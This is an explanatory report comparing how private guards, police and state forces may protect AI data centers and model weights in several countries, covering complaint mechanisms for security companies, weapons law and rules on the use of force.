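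If the complaint continues, the secretariat reviews the security company's own grievance procedure. If it seems adequate, the secretariat has 30 days to tell the technician his options, which can include complaining to the company whose guard shot him. If it is inadequate, he should get an offer of help or outside mediation within 60 days. Both deadlines can change. The secretariat closes the complaint if he rejects every procedure on offer.

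The Association cannot order the company to pay him. The Code requires companies to have enough money or insurance to cover the liabilities they can reasonably expect, but he would need a settlement or a court judgment to get any of it.

The board can separately ask the company to correct its practices, for example by retraining its guards. If the company refuses or doesn't cooperate in good faith, the board can suspend it or end its membership. The board therefore doesn't expel a company over the shooting alone if the company makes the requested changes.

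The industry also votes on sanctions. Security companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the 12 board seats. Decisions normally need eight votes, including two from each group, so three industry directors can block a suspension. In April 2026, the board could not formally adopt any resolutions because too few industry directors attended.

ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* reports 48 complaints since 2015. It classifies ten as Code violations but does not indicate whether the Association confirmed them. Two of the five complaints in 2024 concerned the use of force. In 2025 the Association received nine complaints against security companies and had seven active compliance concerns, but terminated no memberships.

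These numbers are very low for companies that work in so many countries. Good behavior may explain some of this, but it seems more likely that most injured people have never heard of the Association or don't expect it to help them.

### Gaps in national law and the talks on a UN instrument

The UN Human Rights Council study found prominent gaps in national laws and called for a comprehensive, legally binding instrument. Most states reported that their laws covered only private security companies, not private military companies.

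Some states let their courts try offences committed abroad. South Africa treats a violation of its private security law in another country as if it had happened at home. US law covers certain contractors who support the Department of Defense, and Australian law covers contractors hired by government agencies. The US rule would not normally cover a guard hired by an AI company for a commercial data center. The study also found that some South American states prohibit serving police officers and soldiers from doing private security work, so a site owner there may not be able to hire off-duty police as guards.

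Governments began their own talks in 2017, when the Human Rights Council created an intergovernmental working group. Its mandate is to develop an international framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), which leaves open whether the framework will be binding. The Council renewed the mandate in 2020 and 2023, according to ICoCA (2025), which takes part in the talks.

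The group last met from April 27 to 30, 2026. Some governments objected that parts of the proposed text conflicted with their national laws or existing international obligations, and others feared it would needlessly regulate companies that already work lawfully, according to DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026). The talks had not produced a final text by July, when DCAF published the article.

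Critics want the draft to be stronger. According to Geneva Academy's *New working paper identifies regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument*, researcher Nikoloz Mosidze found critical shortcomings in the fifth draft and called for stronger standards to stop security companies from contributing to the spread of weapons. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* asks for privacy protections throughout the revised fifth draft because these companies increasingly use surveillance technology. Such protections could affect data centers even where guards are unarmed, since much of their work is watching cameras and checking visitors.

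### Voluntary codes or a treaty

Voluntary codes can work without waiting for governments to agree, because a security company that might ignore a distant regulator has good reason to meet a large customer's requirements. ICoCA attributes much of its growth to customers that require bidders to be certified, particularly in Iraq and Somalia. The East Africa Crude Oil Pipeline requires all its security companies to join the Association.

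This pressure works only where customers apply it. Some affiliates never seek certification because they cannot afford the work involved or because their customers do not require it. The companies most likely to abuse people may also have customers who don't look closely at their conduct.

A treaty could do more for someone a guard has shot. Wallace (2017) argued that international law gives victims of corporate human rights abuses weak rights to a remedy, and that the problem is especially serious with security companies because they so often work overseas. DCAF wants the UN instrument to clarify when courts in one country can try crimes committed in another, and to give victims better access to compensation. Under such rules, the technician might be able to take his case to a court in another country if the host state's courts refused to hear it.

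A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and a host state with weak courts could decline to join. I think victims need a treaty more than they need another voluntary code, but for now a data center owner choosing a guard company has only the Code to use.

### What to put in the guard contract

A data center owner that requires certification gets a contractor whose policies an outside body has checked. The Code also requires the company to agree its rules on force with the client, so the owner can insist before the first shift that guards never shoot to protect model weights. The contract should fill some of the gaps in the Association's process:

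- The company must hold full certification, since affiliate status does not require it.
- Any subcontractor must meet the same standards. ICoCA itself wants to strengthen oversight of certified companies that pass work to smaller firms.
- After any shooting, the company must send its report to the owner within a fixed time and send a copy to the Association.
- The owner can end the contract if the Association suspends the company.

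The owner could also become an observer of the Association, a status open to clients that support the Code. Observer status would give the owner contacts and advice, but it is weak evidence of good security because observers had no formal terms of reference as of April 2026.

The Code requires companies to obtain every weapons authorization that the law demands and forbids them to possess or use illegal weapons, so certification does not replace a gun permit. A certified company that had armed guards at a site in Iraq would still have to leave its guards unarmed at a data center in England.

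## Japan: unarmed guards backed by the police

Private guards in Japan do not carry guns on land, except for some Japanese guards on US military bases. The police provide armed protection and keep squads with rifles and submachine guns at nuclear plants. A new data center would probably start with unarmed guards and a phone line to the police, which is what most private sites have.

Japan had 596,985 guards and 10,949 certified security companies at the end of 2025, according to the National Police Agency's *令和７年における警備業の概況*, an annual overview of the industry. More than a fifth of the guards were 70 or older.

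### Certified companies and guards without special powers

Each Japanese prefecture has its own police force and a public safety commission that oversees it. Under the Security Services Act of 1972, a security company needs certification from a commission to operate. The National Police Agency (NPA) coordinates the prefectural forces, and its circular *警備業法等の解釈運用基準について（通達）* (2024) explains to them how to interpret the Act.

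A foreign security company needs certification even for a short job. The commission checks for criminal records and links to organized crime, and it also looks at anyone with real control over the company. According to the NPA, such people often include shareholders with 5 percent or more, so a foreign contractor may have to answer questions about its investors.

The Act covers guarding that a company does for someone else under contract. A landlord needs certification if he promises his tenants to watch for and prevent incidents, but not if he only looks after his own building. Therefore, a data center operator that rents a hall to an AI company and promises to guard the servers probably needs certification, unless it leaves the guarding to a certified contractor.

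Under Article 15, the Act gives companies and guards no special powers. The NPA explains that guarding resembles police work but differs in nature, because a company guards one client for profit while the police protect public order. Guards act within the client's private rights over the property, so they can control the entrance and tell a trespasser to leave.

Anyone in Japan, including a guard, may arrest a person caught committing a crime. But a guard who catches a thief and then spends a long time going through his belongings and checking his identity violates Article 15. The guard should hand the thief to the police.

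### Batons, staffs and shields

Article 17 of the Act lets each prefecture restrict what guards carry to protect themselves. Kanagawa, the prefecture just south of Tokyo, sets its limits in the Kanagawa Public Safety Commission's *警備業法第17条第１項の規定に基づく護身用具の携帯の禁止及び制限に関する規則* (1972). Guards there may have:

- a round baton up to 90 centimetres long, weighing no more than 460 grams
- a staff up to 130 centimetres long, weighing no more than 690 grams
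- a *sasumata*, a pole with a fork at the end for pinning somebody at a distance
- a shield that is not made of metal.

None of it may have sharp parts. Guards may carry other gear only if it would not badly frighten people or seriously injure them.

Guards may carry a staff, the longer stick, only under extra conditions. They may carry one when they respond to remote alarms or escort valuables or nuclear fuel. At a fixed site, they may carry one only if police officers are already standing guard there and the site is on a list that includes nuclear facilities, consulates, government buildings, power stations and waterworks.

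The list also covers similar sites where a terrorist attack would seriously disrupt many people's lives. It does not name data centers, though one that runs systems for hospitals or banks might qualify. A data center that only trains AI models would be less likely to qualify.

In Kanagawa, site owners generally cannot substitute squads with batons for armed guards, because guards who work as an organized group may carry batons only at racetracks and may not carry staffs. The NPA also tells prefectural police to discourage guards from carrying protective gear when they have little need for it, such as during the day.

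### No gun licence for guarding

The Firearms and Swords Control Law generally prohibits gun possession. The prefectural commission can license a specific gun for a specific use, such as hunting or killing harmful animals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Firearms And Swords Control Law*, an older official outline. The outline does not list guarding people or property as one of these uses. A guard who owns a licensed hunting gun cannot bring it to work at a data center.

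Japan made an exception at sea in 2013, when it allowed private armed guards on Japanese-flagged ships in waters with many pirates. *Japanese Flag* (Williams, 2014) reports that the law covers oil tankers. The British exception is wider, since it includes passenger ships and other cargo ships.

### Self-defence and necessity

Article 36 of the Penal Code allows people to do what is necessary to protect their own or another person's rights against "imminent and unlawful infringement" (Japanese Law Translation, *Penal Code*, 1907). Those rights include property, so a guard may use some force to stop someone from cutting a power cable. Unlike Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the wording of Article 36 does not rule out lethal force to protect property.

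The difference is probably small in practice. A guard who goes beyond the limits of self-defence commits a crime, although the court may reduce or waive the punishment. Beating an unarmed man to death to save a rack of servers would almost certainly go beyond those limits.

Article 37 provides a defense of necessity for acts that avert a present danger to life, body, liberty or property, even if nobody is attacking. A guard who breaks a neighbor's gate to reach a burning transformer could rely on it. The harm he causes must not exceed the harm he prevents, so necessity does not excuse killing somebody to protect equipment. The defense also excludes people with a special professional duty, such as police officers and firefighters. It is less clear whether this exclusion applies to a guard whose contract requires him to face certain dangers.

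Neither article permits a guard to keep a gun in case he needs one. If he shot a raider to save a colleague's life, he might have a good defence to the killing and still be punished for possessing the gun.

### Police squads at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have private guards and armed police. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力施設のテロ対策* explains that the law on nuclear reactors requires operators to provide fences, sensors, cameras, guard patrols and strict control of people and vehicles. Police units are stationed at the plants, and Coast Guard vessels watch from the sea, but the regulator notes that the reactor law does not require either force.

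The officers come from riot police firearms squads. The National Police Agency (NPA)'s *テロ等の未然防止のための原子力関連施設の警戒警備の強化*, from around 2011, lists their equipment as rifles, machine pistols and vehicles that can withstand bullets and explosions. In the 2007 presentation *警察における原子力関連施設に対する防護*, Ikeuchi, an NPA official, calls the automatic weapons submachine guns.

Police began guarding the plants around the clock after the September 2001 attacks in the United States. Ikeuchi also listed better equipment for the squads among the measures taken after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

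The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant happened after an earthquake and tsunami cut off its power and cooling. The NPA concluded that terrorists could cause a similar disaster by attacking the same systems. In *原子力関係経費 平成24年度概算要求ヒアリング* (2011), the agency asked for 307 million yen to improve the squads' ability to deal with bombs. A data center also depends on power and cooling, though losing them would not release radiation.

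Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants reopened the debate in March 2022. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told parliament that the government would discuss dedicated police units for nuclear plants, according to Jiji Press's *「原発に専従警備隊」を議論 岸田首相、国連改革の必要性強調* (2022). He wanted to examine whether other prefectures could copy Fukui, which already had such a unit.

That December, the government set up liaison councils in the 13 prefectures with major nuclear sites, as the National Police Agency's *原子力発電所等警備連絡会議の設置等について* (2022) announced. Each council brings together the prefectural police chief, the Coast Guard, the army, the nuclear regulator and the heads of the sites to prevent gaps in the response as a threat grows. The police handle the councils' administration, according to the Ministry of Defense's *原子力発電所等警備連絡会議の設置について* (2022).

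The Coast Guard enforces the law at sea and belongs to the transport ministry, not the armed forces. Before the Tokyo Olympics, it planned to station two new 1,500-ton patrol vessels with helipads at Tsuruga in Fukui, near several nuclear plants, according to Japan Today's *Japan to deploy large patrol boats to guard nuclear plants*. Vessels of similar size cost about 6 billion yen each. Patrol vessels could help protect a coastal data center only against attackers who came by sea.

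### When soldiers may guard a site on land

The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, do not normally guard private sites. Under the Self-Defense Forces Act, the prime minister can order them to maintain public security if an emergency is too serious for the ordinary police, but must then ask parliament for approval within 20 days. A prefectural governor can also request troops in a grave situation, and the prime minister decides whether to send them.

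After September 2001, the government added a separate order to the Act for guarding places against major terrorist attacks. The order covers only SDF and US military facilities in Japan, so the prime minister could not use it to post soldiers at a nuclear plant or a data center. If another country attacked Japan, the prime minister could order the SDF to defend the country, and soldiers could then protect important sites.

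### An alarm at a data center in Kanagawa

Suppose a sensor goes off at two in the morning on the fence of a foreign-owned data center in Kanagawa.

When an alarm goes off at a remotely monitored site, the security company's control room sends a guard. The NPA counted 512 companies offering this service at the end of 2025. Their 27,145 dedicated staff covered 3.5 million homes and other sites, or about 130 sites per person. The companies had 15 percent fewer patrol cars than in 2021. An AI company with valuable model weights would want guards stationed at the site instead.

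The guard on duty checks the cameras and sees the man with bolt cutters from the earlier examples. The guard can decide whether to confront him, but should call the police on 110 first. If the guard instead sees several men with rifles, his baton is useless, so he should lock the inner doors, get the technicians to safety and keep telling the police where the attackers are.

The prefectural police command center decides which patrol cars to send. Japanese patrol officers carry handguns, so the first armed person to arrive is likely to be an ordinary officer from a nearby station, whereas in Britain the first patrol might have no guns. A few officers with handguns would still struggle against attackers with rifles, and might have to wait outside the building for help.

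Senior officers at the prefectural headquarters decide whether to send the firearms squad. In *機動隊への専門部隊の設置について（通達乙）* (2024), the chief of the Kochi Prefectural Police, a rural force, says such a squad gathers information, keeps the attackers from moving, stops them from killing or wounding people, and arrests them. If the police also send a special counter-terrorist unit, the squad helps it with surveillance and arrests. Soldiers would come only if the prime minister ordered it.

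The law also limits the force armed police officers can use to protect the servers. Under the law on police duties, they may injure someone in self-defence or necessity, or to arrest a suspect in a serious violent crime who resists or flees, if they reasonably believe there is no other way to make the arrest.

A nuclear plant already has a police squad on site when an alarm goes off, but attackers at a data center can continue their attack while the police gather information, choose a unit and drive there.

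### Asking for a standing police post

A data center owner can ask the prefectural police for a permanent armed post but has no right to one. Britain lets private customers pay for armed officers under section 55A, but Japan does not appear to. The police decide where to station their squads. The reasons they give for guarding nuclear plants are the terrorist threat and the damage an attack could do to the country, not the commercial value of the property.

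The owner might make a better case by showing that hospitals, banks or government offices would stop working if the data center went down. A threat against the site would strengthen the case further. Even then, officers at the site would be unavailable for other work.

A more realistic request is for regular police visits. The Nagano Prefectural Police's *「警察官立寄所」標示板の設置基準及び運用方針について（通達）* (2024) sets out how station chiefs designate private premises where patrol officers drop in. Typical examples are banks, convenience stores and museums. The premises must be somewhere a violent crime would be likely to endanger people and officers can realistically visit. Station chiefs can add other places they consider necessary, which could include a data center.

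These visits deter robbers and help officers get to know the building, but they leave it without armed protection most of the time. They also do not count as a standing police guard under the rules on protective gear, so they do not make the site's own guards eligible to carry staffs.

### Robots, drones and economic security

Japan's recent policy for private guards concerns labor shortages more than weapons. In the December 2025 plan *省力化投資促進プラン*, the National Police Agency reported 6.7 job openings for every applicant in the security industry, compared with 1.1 across all occupations. The agency wants companies to use more security robots, drones and virtual guard systems.

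Drones could improve detection by showing a guard who is at the fence before he walks there, but they would not bring an armed officer any sooner. Drones are also a threat, and since 2016 a separate law has restricted flights over and around designated sites, including nuclear plants. A data center owner would need to check whether its site is in a restricted area and get any permission needed to fly its own drones.

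Japan's 2022 economic security law, available in English translation on WIPO Lex, has a chapter on essential infrastructure services. Under that chapter, the government screens designated operators' important equipment and maintenance contracts to prevent hostile suppliers from using them for sabotage. This screening could catch a compromised component before an operator installs it, but it does not provide guards or police for the building.

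### Public control and the risk of a late response

Japan's gun laws are meant to prevent harm by keeping guns rare, and gun crime is very low. If thousands of security companies had armories, thieves would have more places to steal guns from, as South Africa's experience suggests. Strict laws cannot stop every shooting, and in 2022 a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made.

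The other argument for the system is that it keeps armed force under public control, since the police have a duty to everyone, including the suspect, while a guard answers to an employer and a paying client. Age is also a practical reason for caution about arming guards, because many took the job late in life and never expected to fight armed attackers.

The system works well enough against ordinary burglars, because they usually want to leave before the police arrive. It is much weaker against saboteurs, who may finish before a squad arrives. The police evidently accept this argument for nuclear plants, since they keep squads there instead of relying on a phone call.

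A data center without a standing police post has to rely on its barriers until armed police arrive. So before settling the design, the owner should ask the prefectural police how long a firearms squad would take to reach the site at night.

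## India and South Korea: armed guards with public status, paid for by the site

A private company in India can ask the national government for armed officers and pay for them. The officers belong to the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), a national force that also guards airports, power plants, ports and the Delhi Metro. In South Korea, a site owner can hire and pay its own guards with police powers. The police approve each appointment and lend the guards guns.

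### From state factories to private campuses

*The Central Industrial Security Force Act, 1968* created a force to guard industrial sites owned by India's central government. In 1999 India's parliament let the force sell security advice to private companies.

In November 2008, ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai, according to ThePrint. An amendment that took effect on January 10, 2009 allowed India's Central Industrial Security Force to station officers at private and joint-venture sites, which would reimburse the cost. The official reasons, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, were the growing threat from terrorist groups and private industry's contribution to the economy.

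The Act defines a private industrial undertaking as one owned, controlled or managed by anyone other than a government or a public-sector company, so a foreign-owned site seems eligible. Its definition of industry also covers services that parliament may regulate, which probably include data centers.

India's Central Industrial Security Force (CISF) has nearly 200,000 members and guards 361 installations, its director general said in Millennium Post's *DG: CISF guards 361 vital installations across India*. The government has raised the force's approved strength from 162,000 to 220,000, according to NDTV's *CISF Likely To Add 14,000 Personnel Every Year*.

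Very few of these officers work for private companies. The force had six private clients in August 2011 and 12 in July 2022, the latest official count, which a minister gave in Lokmat Times' *CISF providing training to security personnel of state security agencies* (2022). Factly, an Indian data journalism site, listed eight clients in about 2016:

- Infosys, the IT company, at campuses in Bangalore, Mysore and Pune
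- Electronic City, a technology park in Karnataka
- Reliance Industries in Gujarat, where it runs the Jamnagar refinery complex
- Tata Steel in Odisha and Tata's power plant at Mundra
- Patanjali, a consumer goods company, in Uttarakhand.

Infosys is the most useful precedent for an AI company because its campuses hold computers and software engineers, not fuel or chemicals. Reliance is building AI data centers at Jamnagar, but there seems to be no public record of the CISF guarding an AI data center there or anywhere else. The force reorganized its command by type of site in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *CISF Overhauls Command Structure to Secure Key Assets* (2026) lists power, steel, petroleum and seaports among the sectors, but not data centers.

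### Arrest, search and shooting

CISF officers have the same powers at a private site as at a government one. They may arrest without a warrant anyone who assaults or threatens the site's employees, and anyone they reasonably suspect of a serious enough offence against its property. They may also arrest someone who is hiding in a way that suggests he is about to commit such an offence. Officers could therefore arrest the man with bolt cutters from the earlier examples before he touched the fence. If he were only trespassing, they could remove him.

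Officers of sufficient rank may search a suspect and his belongings if waiting for a warrant would let him escape or hide evidence. They must hand anyone they arrest to the police without unnecessary delay. If the suspect is a technician carrying the model weights, the storage device could end up in a police evidence room. Encrypting the weights would protect them better than trying to negotiate an exception.

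The 1968 Act has no separate rule on when officers may shoot, so the general criminal law applies. India's penal code is more permissive than the European Convention on Human Rights because it allows people to kill in defence of property in some cases, including robbery, breaking into a building at night, and attacks with fire or explosives on a building where people live or keep property. They may not do more harm than the defence requires, and they lose this right if there is time to get help from the authorities.

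These rules might cover a raider who breaks into the server hall at night, but not a technician who walks out with the weights, unless he gives officers reason to fear death or serious injury. Officers also could not kill him to complete an arrest, because Indian law forbids this unless the offence is punishable by death or life imprisonment.

An officer who is sued or prosecuted can escape liability by proving that he acted on the orders of a competent authority. A case must begin within three months. It is unclear whether a site manager could count as a competent authority, so managers should leave orders about shooting to the force's own commanders.

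### Getting officers for a data center

Suppose the foreign company builds its data center near Hyderabad. The managing director, meaning whoever controls the business, writes to the head of the CISF to explain why the site needs officers. The Act requires the state government's consent for companies that states control, but not for private companies.

The government then considers the threat. In *Security Cover to Private Sector Units* (2011), the Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that it provided officers based on requests and "threat perception". In an earlier answer, the ministry limited private deployments to core industries and required a detailed security survey first. The Infosys campuses show that the government can interpret "core" broadly, but the company would still need evidence of a threat.

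The director general makes the formal decision, subject to any general directions from the central government, so the company has to satisfy the Home Ministry too. He also decides how many officers the site needs. If a company wants ten officers at the gate but the force decides after its survey that a hundred are necessary, the company would have to pay for all of them.

The officers' commander works under the managing director's "general supervision, direction and control". That gives the company more influence than it would have in Britain, where the chief constable commands the armed officers a customer pays for. But directions from the central government or the director general override the manager's, so in a dispute between the company and the Indian government, the officers would have to follow the government.

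The deployment has no fixed end date. If the company wants the officers to leave, it must give three months' notice and pay until the notice expires or they go. Before 2009, the notice period was one month. The director general can withdraw the officers if the need has passed or "for any other reason", and only has to inform the company beforehand, so the company could lose its guards in much less than three months.

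A company that fails to get officers can still buy the force's security advice, which could be worth doing before construction.

### What the officers cost

The best published figures are from 2015/16. According to Factly, the eight private clients had 1,128 officers and paid an average of 310,000 rupees per officer that year. That comes to about 350 million rupees, or a little over $5 million at the exchange rate of the time. Infosys had more than a third of the officers, so its share would have been at least 117 million rupees.

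Staffing a post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. Twenty posts at the Hyderabad data center would need 100 officers, who would have cost 31 million rupees in 2015/16, less than half a million dollars. Government pay has risen since then, so the cost would be higher now. Even at several times that price, the officers would cost very little compared with the chips they protect, so getting approval is likely to be harder than finding the money.

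### Private guards and their guns

The Private Security Agencies (Regulation) Act 2005 covers ordinary private guards and requires security companies to have a licence. The Act does not cover the CISF, because its definition of a private security agency, quoted in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for license/recognition to training institutes* (2023), excludes government agencies.

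In India, a security company's licence does not entitle its guards to carry guns, because the Arms Act 1959 requires a separate licence to have or carry a firearm. Security companies often recruit people who already have a licensed gun, typically former soldiers with shotguns. If a guard resigns, he takes the gun with him. A site owner should check that the guard's gun licence permits armed guard work at the site, since a licence for personal protection may not.

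Armed private guards are therefore legal in India but uncommon, as the Small Arms Survey's 2011 estimate suggested. A few shotguns would also be a poor defence against gunmen with military rifles, like the Mumbai attackers.

### Mixed deployments

The Indian government wants private guards to do more of the work that does not require a gun. Home Minister Amit Shah argued in March 2022 that the CISF alone could not protect private industry across the whole country, according to Udayavani's *Hybrid security model of CISF, pvt agencies required in future* (2022). He suggested the force could gradually hand sites over to private security companies. In March 2026 he said the force would soon protect private industrial groups "in hybrid mode", according to a Ministry of Home Affairs press release. The release does not explain how the force and the companies would divide the work.

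About 55,000 CISF officers, more than a quarter of the force, guard 74 airports. Under new staffing rules from October 2026, trained private guards would gradually take over unarmed duties, and each airport would need 30 to 60 fewer CISF officers per shift, according to Daily Pioneer's *Home Ministry to review plan to reduce CISF deployment at airports* (2026). The CISF would keep armed protection, the perimeter, mobile patrols and the quick response teams. The plan was awaiting Home Ministry approval in mid-November. It is also meant to contain the cost of passenger security, according to Hindustan Times' *CISF deployment at airports to reduce* (2026).

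The CISF has begun training the private guards who will work alongside it at ports. An initial group of 66 attended courses in Mumbai and Chennai, according to The Tribune's *CISF moves towards hybrid port security, trains private guards*. In February 2026, the Directorate General of Shipping's *Mandatory Training Requirements for Security Personnel engaged by the Port Facilities* approved the CISF's course for port security staff.

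A data center could use the same arrangement. Private guards would check visitors and watch cameras, and a smaller armed CISF team would patrol the fence and respond to attacks. This would be cheaper than a full CISF deployment and take fewer officers from a stretched force. But a private guard who misses something on a camera would delay the CISF team, so the two groups would need to share a control room and practise together.

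Individual states may also supply officers. Chhattisgarh, which has many mines and steel plants, passed a law in 2025 to create its own industrial security force. The Hitavada's *Chhattisgarh’s SISF to run on industry-funded deployment model* reports that industry will fund the deployments and that the first officers will probably come from the state's existing armed police.

### South Korea's special guard police

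South Korea's special guard police, or *cheongwon gyeongchal*, are employees of the site they protect. A 1962 law lets the operator of an important facility apply to the provincial police commissioner for permission to have them. Eligible sites include government bodies, foreign institutions, banks, broadcasters, communications companies and other facilities that need strong protection for the sake of public order or the national economy. An AI data center could plausibly qualify.

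The operator chooses the guards but needs the commissioner's approval to appoint them. It pays their wages, which may not fall below a minimum set by the police, and covers their uniforms and training. Inside the area they protect, the guards have the powers under the law on police duties that are needed to protect the site, but they may not investigate crimes. The operator and the chief of the local police station supervise them.

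The operator donates the guns to the state. If the guards' work requires them, the commissioner can, at the operator's request, have the local police station lend them to the guards. The police therefore keep control of the guns, even though the operator pays the guards.

For a data center owner, the main advantage over the Indian system is continuity, because the owner picks guards it trusts and they can spend years learning the building. But these guards are much harder to dismiss than a contractor's. The law allows dismissal only on grounds such as a criminal sentence, a disciplinary offence or incapacity, and the owner may not abolish their posts just to replace them with armed private guards.

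### Objections to paid public forces

In India, being able to pay has not been enough to get officers, though such systems can be criticized for selling public protection to companies that can afford it. The Home Ministry's early answer on private deployments reported requests from two schools and 75 other organizations, far more than the number of private sites that received officers. The 1,128 officers at private sites were no more than about 1 percent of the force, based on the total in The Quint's *CISF, With 1.14 L Personnel, Provides Security to 8 Pvt Companies*.

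The harder problem is staffing, since a fee pays an officer's salary but training another officer takes time. The CISF had 28,342 vacant posts in March 2026, according to ThePrint's *Over 93,000 posts vacant in CAPFs* (2026). While those posts remain empty, an officer assigned to a private campus is unavailable to a port or power plant. South Korea largely avoids this problem because each site recruits its own guards.

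Divided loyalty is a risk in both countries. An officer who spends years at a comfortable private campus may come to see the company as his employer, and overlook its misconduct or treat protesters as its enemies. In August 2025, the Home Ministry told the CISF to rotate officers regularly out of "private sector establishments and comfortable duty stations", according to The Week (2025). Rotation should weaken those ties, but it also removes officers who have learned the site. Divided loyalty could be a worse problem in South Korea, where the operator chooses the guards and pays their wages, although the police can reject an appointment or deny a guard a gun.

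Owners of AI models may worry more about the guards' loyalty to the state. CISF officers must obey the Indian state, and a foreign company cannot rule out that the state will one day want something in the building. The company should keep the officers at the perimeter and out of rooms where someone could copy the model weights.

A site might also stop paying. The CISF's director general has broad power to withdraw officers and could use it if bills went unpaid, but withdrawing them from a site that terrorists might attack would endanger the public as well as the debtor. The government would probably keep the officers there and argue about the money. Payment in advance would avoid much of this problem, and an AI company could easily afford it.

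Approval may also take too long for a company in a hurry to open a data center. The Indian Act sets no deadline for deciding, and officers arrive only after the threat assessment and survey. Some delay is reasonable when the state is deciding where to send armed people. The company can apply during construction, but it should not move valuable model weights into the building on the assumption that it will be approved.

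## The Gulf states: state forces at critical sites

Private guards in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may carry guns if the authorities approve, but a state force protects Abu Dhabi's oil installations and controls entry to the country's nuclear plant. Armed guards offer little protection against air attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain on March 1, 2026. In April, Iran threatened one of the largest AI campuses under construction outside the United States.

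### Private guards in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. (37) of 2006 Concerning Private Security Companies* (2006) lets guards acquire and carry weapons if the security authorities approve and both the company and the guard have licences. Executive regulations determine which weapons guards may have and when they may use them. Anyone who breaks these rules faces imprisonment and a fine of at least one million dirhams, about $272,000.

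The law confines security companies to "preventive security protection" and bars them from doing the work of law enforcement officers. An armed guard could presumably stand at a data center's gate, but the owner should not plan to use guards to fight raiders inside the building.

In the UAE, a security company's licence covers only the emirate that issued it, except for moving cash and for bodyguards who travel with a client. The interior ministry or the emirate's police supervises the company. Dubai Police has a general department for the security of organizations and facilities, according to Al-Ittihad's *عبدالله المري يتفقّد «أمن الهيئات والمنشآت والطوارئ»* (2026).

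The licence also covers only one class of work. The fee table in the United Arab Emirates' *Cabinet Resolution No. (48) of 2019* (2019) includes a "vital installation security license", so the government evidently expects private companies to work at some critical sites. This licence costs 20,000 dirhams, twice as much as a licence to guard banks or hospitals, and an AI company could easily afford either.

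Weapons law is a bigger obstacle. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law No. 17* (2019) exempts the armed forces, police and security forces from licensing, and reserves ordinary weapons licences for Emirati citizens. It also bans people from carrying weapons at "vital facilities", even with a licence, unless they are employees who received the weapons to perform their duties.

An Emirati guard at a data center could therefore probably carry a gun his employer issued. It is less clear whether a foreign guard could. The decree exempts people whose jobs require weapons from the licensing requirements but leaves the details to an implementing regulation. A company that wants to bring experienced guards from home should assume it cannot arm them until Emirati officials confirm in writing that it can.

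The licensing authority can refuse an application without giving a reason, and the minister can withdraw a licence whenever security requires it. The company can complain to the minister and then go to court. The decree also applies in the UAE's free zones, where foreign businesses often get more favorable rules.

Most security guards in the UAE probably had no weapon of any kind when the interior ministry introduced a new licensing system some years ago. The National's *Security guards to be allowed canes* reported that guards could use pepper spray, canes or handcuffs only if they had the training and a licence. The country then had 30,000 guards in 404 licensed companies.

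### The National Guard at oil and nuclear sites

In 2007, Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, created an authority to protect critical infrastructure. In 2012 it transferred the work to the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority (CICPA), which operated under the armed forces' general directorate and was responsible for petroleum installations on land and at sea, according to Mondaq's *Carrying Out Business On ADNOC Facilities And CICPA Security Passes*.

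CICPA is now part of the National Guard. Binnie (2023), in *IDEX 2023*, reported the name change after seeing "National Guard" painted on two of its patrol vessels at a naval exhibition. The force had a coastguard and a land component that protected Abu Dhabi's energy infrastructure. A later UAE decree cites a 2022 federal law that established the National Guard Command. Abu Dhabi's laws had created the earlier authorities, so the federal law may have given the force a role in other emirates.

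The force controls who enters the sites it protects. Everyone who works at the Barakah nuclear power plant, including subcontractors' staff, needs a valid permit from the National Guard Command before entering, according to *Physical Security*, a notice from the state nuclear company, ENEC. ADNOC's *Port Security* places three of the state oil company's ports under the security measures of CICPA, the force's old name. Ships at those ports can generally change crews or take on supplies only in an emergency and with approval.

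A data center under the same system would get a state force that already knows how to protect large industrial sites, but its owner would lose some control over who enters. A late permit for an overseas engineer, for example, could delay repairs to a cooling system. The owner should ask the government early whether it classes the site as critical infrastructure and, if so, who would issue the permits.

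### Saudi Arabia's guard law and AI projects

Saudi Arabia regulates private guards under a fourteen-article law from 2005 and executive regulations from 2006. According to Saudipedia's *Law of Private Security Services* (2025), the law covers companies that recruit and prepare civilian guards to protect private or public establishments. The government released a draft amendment in 2021.

A licence to supply civilian guards does not necessarily allow them to carry guns, and the UAE's rules on armed guards do not apply in Saudi Arabia. A foreign company should therefore ask the Saudi authorities separately about weapons, the guards' nationality and which state force would respond to an attack.

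The question matters because Saudi Arabia's plans are large. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity there, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In September 2026 the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centers. It said the work was on schedule despite the war with Iran.

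### The Stargate UAE campus

In May 2025, the UAE and US presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

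IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), published in mid-November, reported that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were still due to start running by the end of the year. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

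The best published account of security at a G42 site concerns an older data center that G42 ran with Microsoft. A group of American researchers toured it in late 2024, and four of them described the visit in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Representatives of the two companies said the site's security controls matched typical US commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence to dispute this, but a guided tour is a much weaker test than an independent inspection.

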